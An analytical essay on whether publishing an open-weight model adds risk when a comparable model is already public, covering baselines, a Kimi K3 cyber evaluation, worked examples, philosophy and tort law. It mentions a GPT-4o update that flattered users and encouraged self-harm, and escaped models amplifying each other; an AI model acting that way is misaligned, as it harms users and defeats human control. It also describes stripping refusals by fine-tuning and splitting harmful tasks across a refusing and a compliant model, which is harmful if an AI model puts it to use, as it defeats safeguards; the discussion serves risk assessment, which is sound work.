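# The value of withholding model weights when a comparable open model is already public

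## Marginal risk and the claim that a second release adds nothing

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish such models in China, and Meta and OpenAI have done so in the United States. The public can use many other models only through an app or a programming interface. Publishing a model's weights creates a risk if the model could help someone do harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A common reply is that publication adds almost no risk when a similarly capable model is already public, since anyone intent on misuse can use that one. If so, a developer that withholds its weights for safety gives up the benefits of openness for very little added safety. Whether the reply is right depends on what publication makes permanent and on what the new model is compared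 with.

### What publication makes permanent

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the resulting weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.

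Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to work in a neglected language or draft legal documents. Researchers can study its internals. Anyone with the weights can also pass them on, so limits on who may have them are hard to enforce, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023.

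Releasing a model's weights weakens safeguards against misuse. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off a filter shipped with the weights.

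Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain when the model is released, but they are easy to remove. A small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to generate those examples, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and the developer Z.ai. One competent team can also remove the refusals and upload the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The most durable protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover, although a user can still give the model the missing information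 at the time of use.

A developer can roll back a closed model or release its weights later, but it cannot recall weights once they are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere.

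### Added risk as a difference

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. Absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data. A comparison can still be meaningful when nobody knows the absolute probabilities.

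The idea is easier to handle in symbols. Let S be the set of models whose weights are already public, and let R(S) be the risk from some threat, meaning the likelihood of harm weighted by its severity, in a world where those models are available. A developer now considers publishing a model m. Then

added risk of m = R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S)

where S ∪ {m} is the same set with m put in. The absolute risk after the release is the first term alone, R(S ∪ {m}), whoever caused it.

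The risk added by releasing a model depends on when it is released as well as on the model itself. Suppose a certain kind of fraud costs $100 million a year when no open-weight model exists. Developer A publishes a model, and the annual cost rises to $140 million. Developer B then publishes one that is about as good, and the cost rises to $141 million. B's release has added $1 million, although the absolute risk is $141 million. If B had gone first, its release would have added roughly $40 million and A's roughly $1 million, even though the two models and the final outcome would be the same.

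The difference in the formula should be expressed in units of harm, not in percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks: a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. The difference can also be negative, because defenders use open-weight models too, for instance to look for flaws in their own software.

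The no-added-risk claim holds that R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S) is near zero whenever S already contains a comparable model, one that matches m on the capability in question. In a version that most of its defenders would accept, Tse and colleagues write that where an open model merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, its "net added risk is minimal". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to an actual release. Its evaluators tested CWM, a Meta model, on chemical and biological knowledge and on designing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. CWM scored at or below three other open models (Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick), so the evaluators concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe in those two fields.

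The tests measured capability, not harm, so inferring equal harm from equal scores requires further assumptions about how misusers find and choose their models.

Both sides of this argument can appeal to irreversibility. It is the main reason for caution about publishing m, but the earlier release is just as irreversible, so the developer of m has to take S as given. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers wrote that because they could not meaningfully intervene after release, they gave more weight to what their model added to existing technology than they had for their previous releases.

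### The framework of 2024

The current use of "marginal risk" in debates about open models comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors wrote it while the US government was preparing a report on widely available model weights, and they thought the two sides of the debate were not addressing each other's arguments. They defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to threats including sexual images of real people made without consent.

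1. **Threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures.
2. **Existing risk.** How much of this harm happens without open models? Photoshop had long served the purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques.
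3. **Existing defences.** Social media platforms can take such images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one specific person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, non-experts find it far easier to use than Photoshop. There were already several real incidents.
5. **Ease of defence.** Many of the models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Acting against models tailored to this purpose, and against distribution of the images, is.
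6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst says what the result rests on. In this case the authors assumed that people would go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones had robust safeguards.

They judged the marginal risk considerable for these images but low, at that time, for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find such flaws for years, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing so with open models.

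Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk. For the same reason, a study that never measured the added risk cannot show that it is zero. They also noted that the framework provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, covers only threats that somebody has already thought of, and does not make developers and platforms coordinate.

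Steps two and three of the framework concern the world *absent open models*, so in the notation above, S contains no open-weight model. The framework was therefore used to assess how much risk open models as a class add to that from the internet, Photoshop and closed AI services. The no-added-risk claim uses the same subtraction but includes a rival's open model in S. This is legitimate, because the framework allows other baselines. But finding that open models add little risk beyond that of web search is different from finding that a tenth open model adds little beyond the ninth.

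### Compared with what?

Williams and colleagues list four baselines analysts can use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date (the models of 2023, for example), the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For an open-weight release, it is worth separating a competitor's closed model from the best open model, because only the closed model still has safeguards around it.

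Kimi K3 shows how much the choice matters. The Chinese company Moonshot launched it in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of that month. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and measured how far each model got without human help. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

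| Baseline | Performance of the baseline | K3 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Would complete all 32 steps in roughly 20 hours | Below |
| Technology of an earlier date: Opus 4.5, a closed model of November 2025 | About as far as GLM-5.2, which averages step 11 | Above |
| An earlier model from the same developer: Kimi K2 Thinking | No score on this test; weaker than Opus 4 on related tasks | Almost certainly above |
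| Best closed US models of July 2026 | Step 28.5 on average | Well below |
| Best earlier open model: GLM-5.2 | Step 11 on average | Above |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is based on AISI's separate comparison of that model with GLM-5.2, and the entry for Kimi K2 Thinking is based on CAISI's evaluation of that model on hacking and software engineering tasks. Two people could accept every measurement and still argue opposite sides, because someone who wanted to call the release harmless could cite the first or fourth row, and someone who wanted to stop it could cite any of the others.

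The baselines are not equally good, though. The human expert is a poor baseline if the worry is about people who are not experts and cannot hire one. The comparison with closed models needs a correction, because the testers had disabled those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets them with the safeguards on. The size of the correction is debatable. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is inherently safe, given how often people have got round the protections of hosted models. The last row is the relevant one for the no-added-risk claim, and on this test it counts against that claim for K3, because GLM-5.2 was public but not comparable.

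Developers do not agree on a baseline, and some do not say which they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports this inconsistency from a review of their safety policies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that baselines vary. The choice also matters over time because a baseline made up of the newest models rises with every release.

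### What a developer could still gain by holding back

Suppose a comparable model is public and nobody can recall it. If the developer of m keeps m entirely private, the safety gain is R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S). But most developers that withhold weights still sell access to the model, and a hosted model also carries some risk. For them, the gain may be smaller, because it is the risk with m's weights public minus the risk with m available only behind the developer's safeguards.

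A developer can stop withholding weights at any time, so the practical alternative to publishing now is often publishing in three months, after more testing or after defenders have had time to prepare. The value of such a delay depends partly on what others publish in the meantime. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if those expected releases are included in S in advance, each company could behave recklessly because it reasons that its competitors will.

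The earlier model stays available whatever the developer does. The question in each case is therefore which threats the developer would reduce by keeping the second model's weights private, by how much, and for how long.

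## When an equal second model would leave misuse unchanged

Two models with equal test scores can cause different amounts of harm, because harm also depends on who has heard of each model and who can run it. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI name three conditions under which misuse would stay the same. Misusers must know of the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The group was writing about companies that weaken the safeguards on their own model because a competitor has released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. The conditions also apply to publishing weights, which weakens safeguards more than most changes to a hosted service do, but whether they are met can change somewhat when both models are open.

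### Knowing of the first model and switching to it

Williams and colleagues call the awareness condition questionable. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and a misuser may choose a famous model over a more capable one. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, someone who would have failed with it may succeed. This problem remains when both models are open. A professional hacker probably follows new releases closely, but a teenager who wants to harass a classmate may know only two or three brand names. Such a person could first hear of open models through news coverage of a large company's release. The no-added-risk claim becomes stronger the longer the first model has been out, because more people learn of it.

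The brief also calls the switching condition questionable, though it describes switching as easy in most cases. The main exception is moving from a closed model to an open one, because a hosted chatbot runs in a browser while an open-weight model needs some setup and either suitable hardware or a rented server. Most of that obstacle disappears when both models are open. Anyone who can run the second can usually run the first by downloading a different file, so the condition is easier to meet here than in the cases the brief considers. It still fails if the second model matches the first on a test but runs on a much cheaper computer.

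### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers. Of these, 40% know of the first open model and half of those can run it, so 200 have a working model. A second, equally capable model is then released. If 70% know of it and 60% of those can run it, 420 have a working model. If the 420 include all of the original 200, the second release has added 220 would-be misusers with a working model, even though it is no more capable than the first.

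That last assumption is the most favorable to the second developer. At most 200 of the 420 people can have had the first model, so the release must add at least 220. If the two groups overlapped only by chance, 84 people (42% of the 200) would be in both, and the release would add 336. If the groups did not overlap, it would add 420.

The addition falls to zero when the second model equips nobody whom the first has not already equipped. There are several ways to get there, again assuming that the smaller group always lies inside the larger:

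| Change to the example | Equipped by the first model | Equipped by the second | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 420 | 220 |
| 60% of those who know of the first model can run it | 240 | 420 | 180 |
| 70% know of the first model | 350 | 420 | 70 |
| Both of these changes to the first model | 420 | 420 | 0 |
| Only 40% know of the second model, and half of those can run it | 200 | 200 | 0 |
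| 70% know of the second model, but only two in seven of those can run it | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With these numbers, awareness matters more than ease of use. A developer would need evidence about both to show that its release was harmless, and capability scores don't provide that evidence.

The example compares numbers of people, but people differ in how much harm they can do. The 220 could not find or run the first model, so they are probably less skilled or less determined than the 200 who could. If the threat is a biological weapon, most of the 220 would presumably fail at some later step, so harm might increase far less than the number of misusers. For fake nude images, where a misuser needs little beyond the model, 220 more people could roughly double the harm.

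The addition may also be temporary. If knowledge of the first model would have spread anyway and equipped the same 420 people a year later, withholding the second model would only have delayed their misuse by up to a year.

### Using two models together

Williams and colleagues think the remaining condition, that a misuser gains nothing from having both models, is unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could get a harmful result from two models when neither would produce it alone. The experimenters usually paired a strong closed model that refused harmful requests, such as Claude 3 Opus, with a weaker open model that mostly complied. They gave the strong model only the difficult but innocent parts of each task, so nobody had to trick it into breaking its rules, and gave the weak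 model the easy, harmful parts. They also had single models work through a divided task alone, to check that any gain came from combining the models and not from dividing the task.

One test used 300 tasks that required writing working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open model Llama 2 70B each succeeded at most about 3% of the time alone but 43% together, the largest gain. Another open model, Mistral 7B, went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B only from 25% to 31%. Combinations also did better than single models at making explicit images, writing hacking scripts and composing manipulative posts for simulated readers. GPT-4 graded the code because having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's models would perform, but success tended to rise as either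 model in a pair became more capable.

The experiment is weaker evidence about two comparable open models than the brief's verdict suggests, because Jones and colleagues did not test such a pair of language models. The gains came mostly from combining a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that complied. A misuser who has removed the refusals from one capable open model already has both capability and compliance. In their formal description of the threat, someone with several copies of one model is no better off than someone with a single copy, and gains only when the models have different strengths. So the more closely the second model resembles the first in everything it does, the less it should add. Two models that match on a hacking test may still differ in other ways, such as whether they can read images.

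The Llama 2 results are more troubling for the no-added-risk claim. Three sizes of the model scored between 0% and about 3% on the flawed-code tasks alone, and an evaluator with only those scores would have called them comparable. Paired with Opus, they succeeded 10%, 4% and 43% of the time. An open model that adds no risk by itself may therefore add considerable risk when paired with a closed one, and an evaluator can find this out only by testing the pairs. Jones and colleagues drew the related conclusion that developers should keep testing a model after its release, because each new model creates new combinations.

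### Where the claim holds for misuse

Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning behind the no-added-risk claim is intuitive. Stricter safeguards on one model may do little for overall safety when a similar model lacks them, and safeguards take time and money.

The defence is quite strong in some cases, such as when the first open model has been public for six months, runs on the same hardware as the second, and circulates in versions with the refusals removed. Nearly all misusers with the skill to carry out a serious attack will know of that model, because they look for good tools, and nearly all can run it. Withholding the second model therefore leaves their options almost unchanged. A critic who objects that the two models might work better together should have to say which abilities complement each other and for what task, because some such combination is always conceivable and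 the bare possibility would count against every release. Withholding the second model also deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of whatever it would have given them.

A principle from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this defence. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four rescuers are enough to save. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth should go elsewhere, because the miners will live either way. Parfit holds that an act benefits or harms people only to the extent that they end up better or worse off than if the person had acted otherwise. Marginal risk rests on the same comparison. By that reasoning, if releasing a model would change nothing, a safety team should not spend months guarding it when it could spend them repairing software that attackers will target with the models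 already public.

All of this applies to skilled misusers and a well-known first model. It does not cover the 220 people in the worked example or unintended harm.

### Accidents and loss of control

An accident, in the brief's sense, is harm from a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice, feeding a user's delusions or assisting a suicide attempt. The victims are not looking for a dangerous model, so the number of accidents depends on how many people use one, regardless of whether they know of another. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accidents to increase when a second company lowers its safeguards, because more users are then exposed.

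The increase from an open release depends on where the second model's users come from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two open models each cause one serious accident a year per 100,000 users, and that the second gains 500,000 users.

- If they all leave the first open model, total accidents do not change.
- If none of them used AI before, there are five more accidents a year.
- If they all leave a hosted service whose safeguards keep the rate at one per 500,000, one accident a year becomes five, an increase of four.

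To show that releasing a second model would leave misuse unchanged, its developer would have to show that the model is as capable and as safe as the first, and that its users come mostly from the first.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Williams and colleagues think an equal second model is even less likely to leave this risk unchanged. In their example, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and two such models could double that probability. The arithmetic is easy to check. Write A for an event caused by the first model and B for one caused by the second. Then

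P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the two events are independent, P(A and B) is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the total is 1.99%, nearly double the probability of either event alone.

But independence is a strong assumption. Developers train models by similar methods on similar data, so both models may well have the same flaw. If B happened in half of the cases in which A did, the chance of at least one event would be 1.5%. If the same hidden flaw caused both events or neither, that chance would stay at 1%, and the second model would have added nothing to it. As long as each model's own chance remains 1%, the total is between 1% and 2%.

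The total risk could exceed 2% if the models interact. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make each more dangerous in the other's presence than alone. They don't estimate the size of this effect. The 1% chance assigned to each model is also only an example. The real chance presumably depends on how many copies people run and what they let those copies do. If a second model merely replaced half the copies of the first, the total might hardly change.

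Parfit counts ignoring very small chances as one of several mistakes in moral arithmetic, and the point applies to a chance of one percentage point or less. His example is a nuclear engineer who ignores any risk of one in a million. If each component in a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors with many components, the risk is soon taken a million times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then is about 63%. The same calculation for fifty independent models at 1% each gives roughly 40%.

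### Responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway

Even if a developer shows that its release would leave the total harm unchanged, critics may object that it should not be among those who make that harm possible. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", examines this kind of dispute through a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but correctly points out that someone else would otherwise do it.

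The philosopher Jonathan Glover thinks the excuse that someone else would do it anyway is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much, because a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would do it, and imagining everyone doing the act under that description gives the same answer as before. Side effects are more useful to consider. A scientist who refuses harmful work can do worthwhile research instead, make the work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects vary with the person, and an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have good reason to take the job. A leading AI developer is well known, so its refusal should count for more with others in the field, though how much more is an empirical question.

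Some people would refuse to release a model whatever the effects. Glover discusses a principle taken from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. The worry about this principle is that one person avoids taking part in a wrong while others lose out. When a model is withheld, those others are the people who would have put it to good use. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, he concludes that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but that many acts only seem to make none.

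Parfit agrees that effects matter, but he counts the effects of sets of acts as well as those of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently, in this case X and Y.

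Two further cases show that a second developer does not always share the blame with the first. In one, X gives the victim a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it works. Y would have done so even without the poison, so the victim would have escaped harm only if both had acted differently, and both are responsible. In the other, Y knows that the victim is about to die of X's poison, and can save a third person's life by an act that also kills the victim at once and without pain. Without the poison there would have been no harm, so X alone is responsible, and Parfit thinks Y does the right thing.

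Applied to open models, these cases make the second developer's guilt depend on what it would have done if the first had withheld its weights. A developer that would still have published resembles the Y who was going to kill anyway. One that publishes only because comparable weights are already out, and whose model brings real benefits, resembles the Y who saves a life. The comparison is imperfect because Parfit's victim is certain to die, while a public model makes no particular crime certain. Any crime committed by one of the 220 newly equipped misusers would not have happened without the second release, so it raises no puzzle about shared causes.

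*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later chapter on such cases, presents an argument against Parfit's account and emphasizes the intentions of the people who act. On that view, a developer's reasons for publishing would matter in themselves.

Courts face a version of the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spent a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. Under the usual "but-for" test, a defendant has caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, so none of the five would be liable. According to the brief, courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

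*Ford Motor Company v. Walter E. Boomer, Administrator* (Millette, 2013), a real asbestos case, set a stricter test. A state trooper had died after breathing brake dust in garages for years, and he may also have been exposed to asbestos in a shipyard. A jury awarded his estate damages against Ford and the successor of a brake manufacturer. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the judge had told jurors to look for a "substantial contributing factor", a phrase they could read in opposite ways. The court allowed liability without but-for causation only if exposure to the defendant's product would have been enough by itself to cause the disease. No single mine in the brief's example meets that condition. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Millette's opinion quotes, is broader. It covers acts that form part of competing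 sets of causes, each set sufficient for the harm, and any two of the mines would be such a set.

American courts rarely apply these exceptions. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a research centre at Harvard Law School, described the theory of multiple sufficient causes as seldom used. Some were then urging the *Restatement*'s publisher to drop it. Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court prefers the but-for test in most cases, including ones with several alleged causes.

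The analogy with AI models is also loose. The *Restatement*'s rule covers simultaneous causes that would each have produced the harm alone (see Sebok 2024). A fraudster usually commits a given fraud with one model, and the other is only an available substitute. The rule fits better where several models contributed to one person's injury, as when different people use different models to make fake nude images of the same victim.

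The *Restatement* justifies its rule on the ground that, without it, a victim would be worse off for having been wronged by two parties instead of one. This supports paying the victim afterwards. The rule could also give a developer a financial motive to withhold a model, even where withholding would not have prevented the injury.

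## The ratchet critique and the replies to it

Under the no-added-risk claim, each newly published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. According to the ratchet critique, total risk can therefore rise a long way without anyone noticing, because each release passes the same test. The name suits open weights because a ratchet turns in only one direction and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

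### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen set out the critique in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper. With a pre-AI baseline, an evaluator asks how much more harm someone could do with the new model than without modern AI, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, and the no-added-risk claim relies on this kind of baseline. Alaga and Chen worry that if developers gradually adopt such baselines, the risk added by each model may look acceptable while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

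The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises the same worry. It reports a high-level consensus that people should judge AI openness by its marginal risk, but adds that a company or regulator must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that threshold stable. Otherwise, small increases in risk could accumulate indefinitely and lead someone to release an unacceptably dangerous technology by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning but appeared to support the method less strongly, describing marginal risk as "one approach" that is complex in practice.

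The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the process "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this warning comes from the companies that make the comparisons.

These are all warnings about what could happen, and how seriously to take them depends on the size and number of the steps.

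### The arithmetic

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Set the starting risk from some threat at 100, and suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may add up to 5% to the current level. If each release uses the whole allowance, then

level after n releases = 100 × 1.05ⁿ

The ninth release raises the level from 148 to 155, more than one and a half times the starting level of 100. The fifteenth raises it from 198 to 208, more than double the starting level, even though every release followed the rule. A ceiling fixed at 100 would have blocked even the first release, which reaches 105. A ceiling of 150 would have allowed eight releases and blocked the ninth.

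Part of the increase comes from setting the allowance as a percentage of current risk. The first release adds 5 units, but the fifteenth adds almost 10. With a fixed allowance of 5 units per release, risk would grow more slowly, reaching 175 after fifteen releases and doubling only at the twentieth, but it would still grow without limit.

A stricter percentage would only slow the increase in risk. At 1% per release, risk still doubles after about seventy releases. *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that developers can pass any such test by splitting the same increase across smaller releases. A model that would add 10% fails the 5% rule, but the developer could publish an intermediate version first and stay within the rule both times. The post also notes that the total increase allowed grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each add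 1% in a month, risk rises by about 10% that month. After a year at that rate, risk would more than triple, compared with a rise of about 13% if only one company added 1% a month.

The example's assumption that every release uses its full allowance is pessimistic. If only five of the fifteen did and the other ten added nothing, the level would end at 128.

### What moves the baseline

If every release added no risk, the level would still be 100 after fifteen releases. The ratchet critique therefore concerns loose applications of the no-added-risk claim and does not refute the claim itself. People can apply the claim loosely in several ways.

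The most obvious is a tolerance above zero. Developers rarely promise to add nothing. They promise that the addition will be "minimal" or "not meaningful", which allows an increase of a few percent.

Measurement error can cause the same ratchet even when the tolerance is zero. Suppose a hacking test cannot reliably separate two models whose scores are less than 3 points apart. Ten developers publish models one after another, each 2 points better than the last, and each developer correctly reports that its model is comparable to the best one available. The tenth model is 20 points better than the one that was public at the start, a gap the test would have shown if the two had been compared directly.

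Even unbiased errors in judging new models push the baseline upwards, because a developer that underrates its model publishes it and raises the baseline permanently, while one that overrates its model withholds it and leaves the baseline unchanged. There is also reason to expect bias. Williams and colleagues note that companies under competitive pressure may misjudge in their own favour, and that a rival's published results may be exaggerated or come from different tests. Developers can find it hard to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. If the rival model has open weights, a developer can at least download it and run the same tests on both.

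Capability tests can also miss an increase altogether, as they would have missed the 220 newly equipped misusers in the earlier worked example.

Finally, a developer may ignore the test. Suppose one publishes a model that raises the level from 100 to 140. Everyone else can now release models of that strength and truthfully say that they add nothing. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. The other developers did not cause the jump, and holding back would not undo it. But a 5% rule that limited them to 105 before the jump now lets them go to 147.

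A moving baseline can also move towards lower risk. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a safer train becomes the standard for the next one. But new trains tend to replace old ones, while old open-weight models stay in circulation after a new one is released. A safer model therefore does not lower the risk from those already public.

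### A developer answers for its own release

Defenders of the post-AI baseline can reply that a developer controls only what it publishes. If fourteen releases have already taken the level to 198, the fifteenth developer cannot return it to 100 by withholding its model. It can prevent only its own addition, so it should weigh only that. Critics accept much of this argument. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as useful for keeping restrictions in proportion to the risk.

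A commenter on the newsletter post illustrates the reply with a numerical example, using a much more extreme threat than open weights. In the example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe. The first superintelligence built decides the outcome. With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third adds less than 3 percentage points, bringing it to 89.3%. Most of the danger therefore comes from having even one developer.

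The post's author conceded that dividing the total risk equally among developers had been too naive. But the third developer adds so little risk only because disaster is already very likely without it. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such a system, the first would add 0.90 percentage points of risk and the third 0.88. When the harms are small and separate, as with most fraud, later developers can add nearly as much harm as the first, unless they only supply people who already had a tool. The argument therefore depends again on whether the earlier model is a full substitute.

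The reply also does not apply to a developer's own sequence of models. A company that publishes fifteen models in a row, comparing each with the one before, controls the whole climb from 100 to 208, so it cannot treat its earlier releases as circumstances someone else created.

### Better defences

Risk depends on defences as well as on models, and defences improve. Software companies repair flaws, banks learn to spot new frauds, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. The 2025 report says that such progress could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Kapoor and colleagues want assessments of marginal risk to anticipate these improvements, and they point out that open models may help with defence.

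If defences cut the risk by 4% for every release that adds 5%, each round would multiply the risk by 1.05 × 0.96, or 1.008, and fifteen rounds would raise it by only about 13%. If the cut were 4.8% or more, the risk would not rise at all.

| Rounds | Releases, defences unchanged | Releases, defences improving | No releases, defences improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 101 | 96 |
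| 5 | 128 | 104 | 82 |
| 9 | 155 | 107 | 69 |
| 15 | 208 | 113 | 54 |

The last column complicates the reply. If defences would have improved at the same rate anyway, the risk would have fallen to 54 without the releases. With them it is 113, about double, just as in the case without better defences. Because the improvement offset the effect of the releases, an observer who watched only the total would see almost no change.

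The reply is stronger if open models cause the improvement, for instance by helping volunteers find and repair flaws in widely used software. The last column is then too optimistic, because some of the progress would not have happened without the releases. An evaluator also has to avoid counting the benefit twice, once in a lower estimate of what each release adds and again in the general trend.

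The result also depends on how often developers release models, because defences improve month by month while the ratchet raises the level with each release. If developers released models twice as often and defences improved at the same monthly rate, defences would cut the level by about 2% per release instead of 4%, and fifteen releases would raise it by roughly 54%.

It is uncertain how fast defences improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI-related threats. The signs are better for software than for biology. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, and Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. In biosecurity, the report cites a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage,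 which AI may increase. A developer that relies on defences improving should therefore say which ones, and show that they are improving against the threat in question.

### The difficulty of measuring absolute risk

Another defence of comparing with current models is that total risk is too hard to estimate, whereas it is easy to give two models the same test. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparative method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. It uses comparison because the true outcomes are often delayed, costly to obtain or unknowable. But an older open model stays in use after a new one is released, unlike the process being replaced in *MARIA*, so we learn less about total risk from knowing that the new model is no worse than the old one.

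A pre-AI baseline, though, is also a comparison. Researchers don't need to know the absolute probability of an attack to ask how much easier a model makes it than a search engine does. They already test this by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. According to the 2025 report, early studies of this kind found that people with 2023 chatbots obtained information about biological weapons at similar rates to people without them.

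Researchers have also begun to estimate risk for whole scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each factor in a scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to attacks such as phishing, data theft and ransomware against a small business. It compares a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI with a case in which they all use it fully. The results depend heavily on expert judgment, but they show that a fixed baseline is workable.

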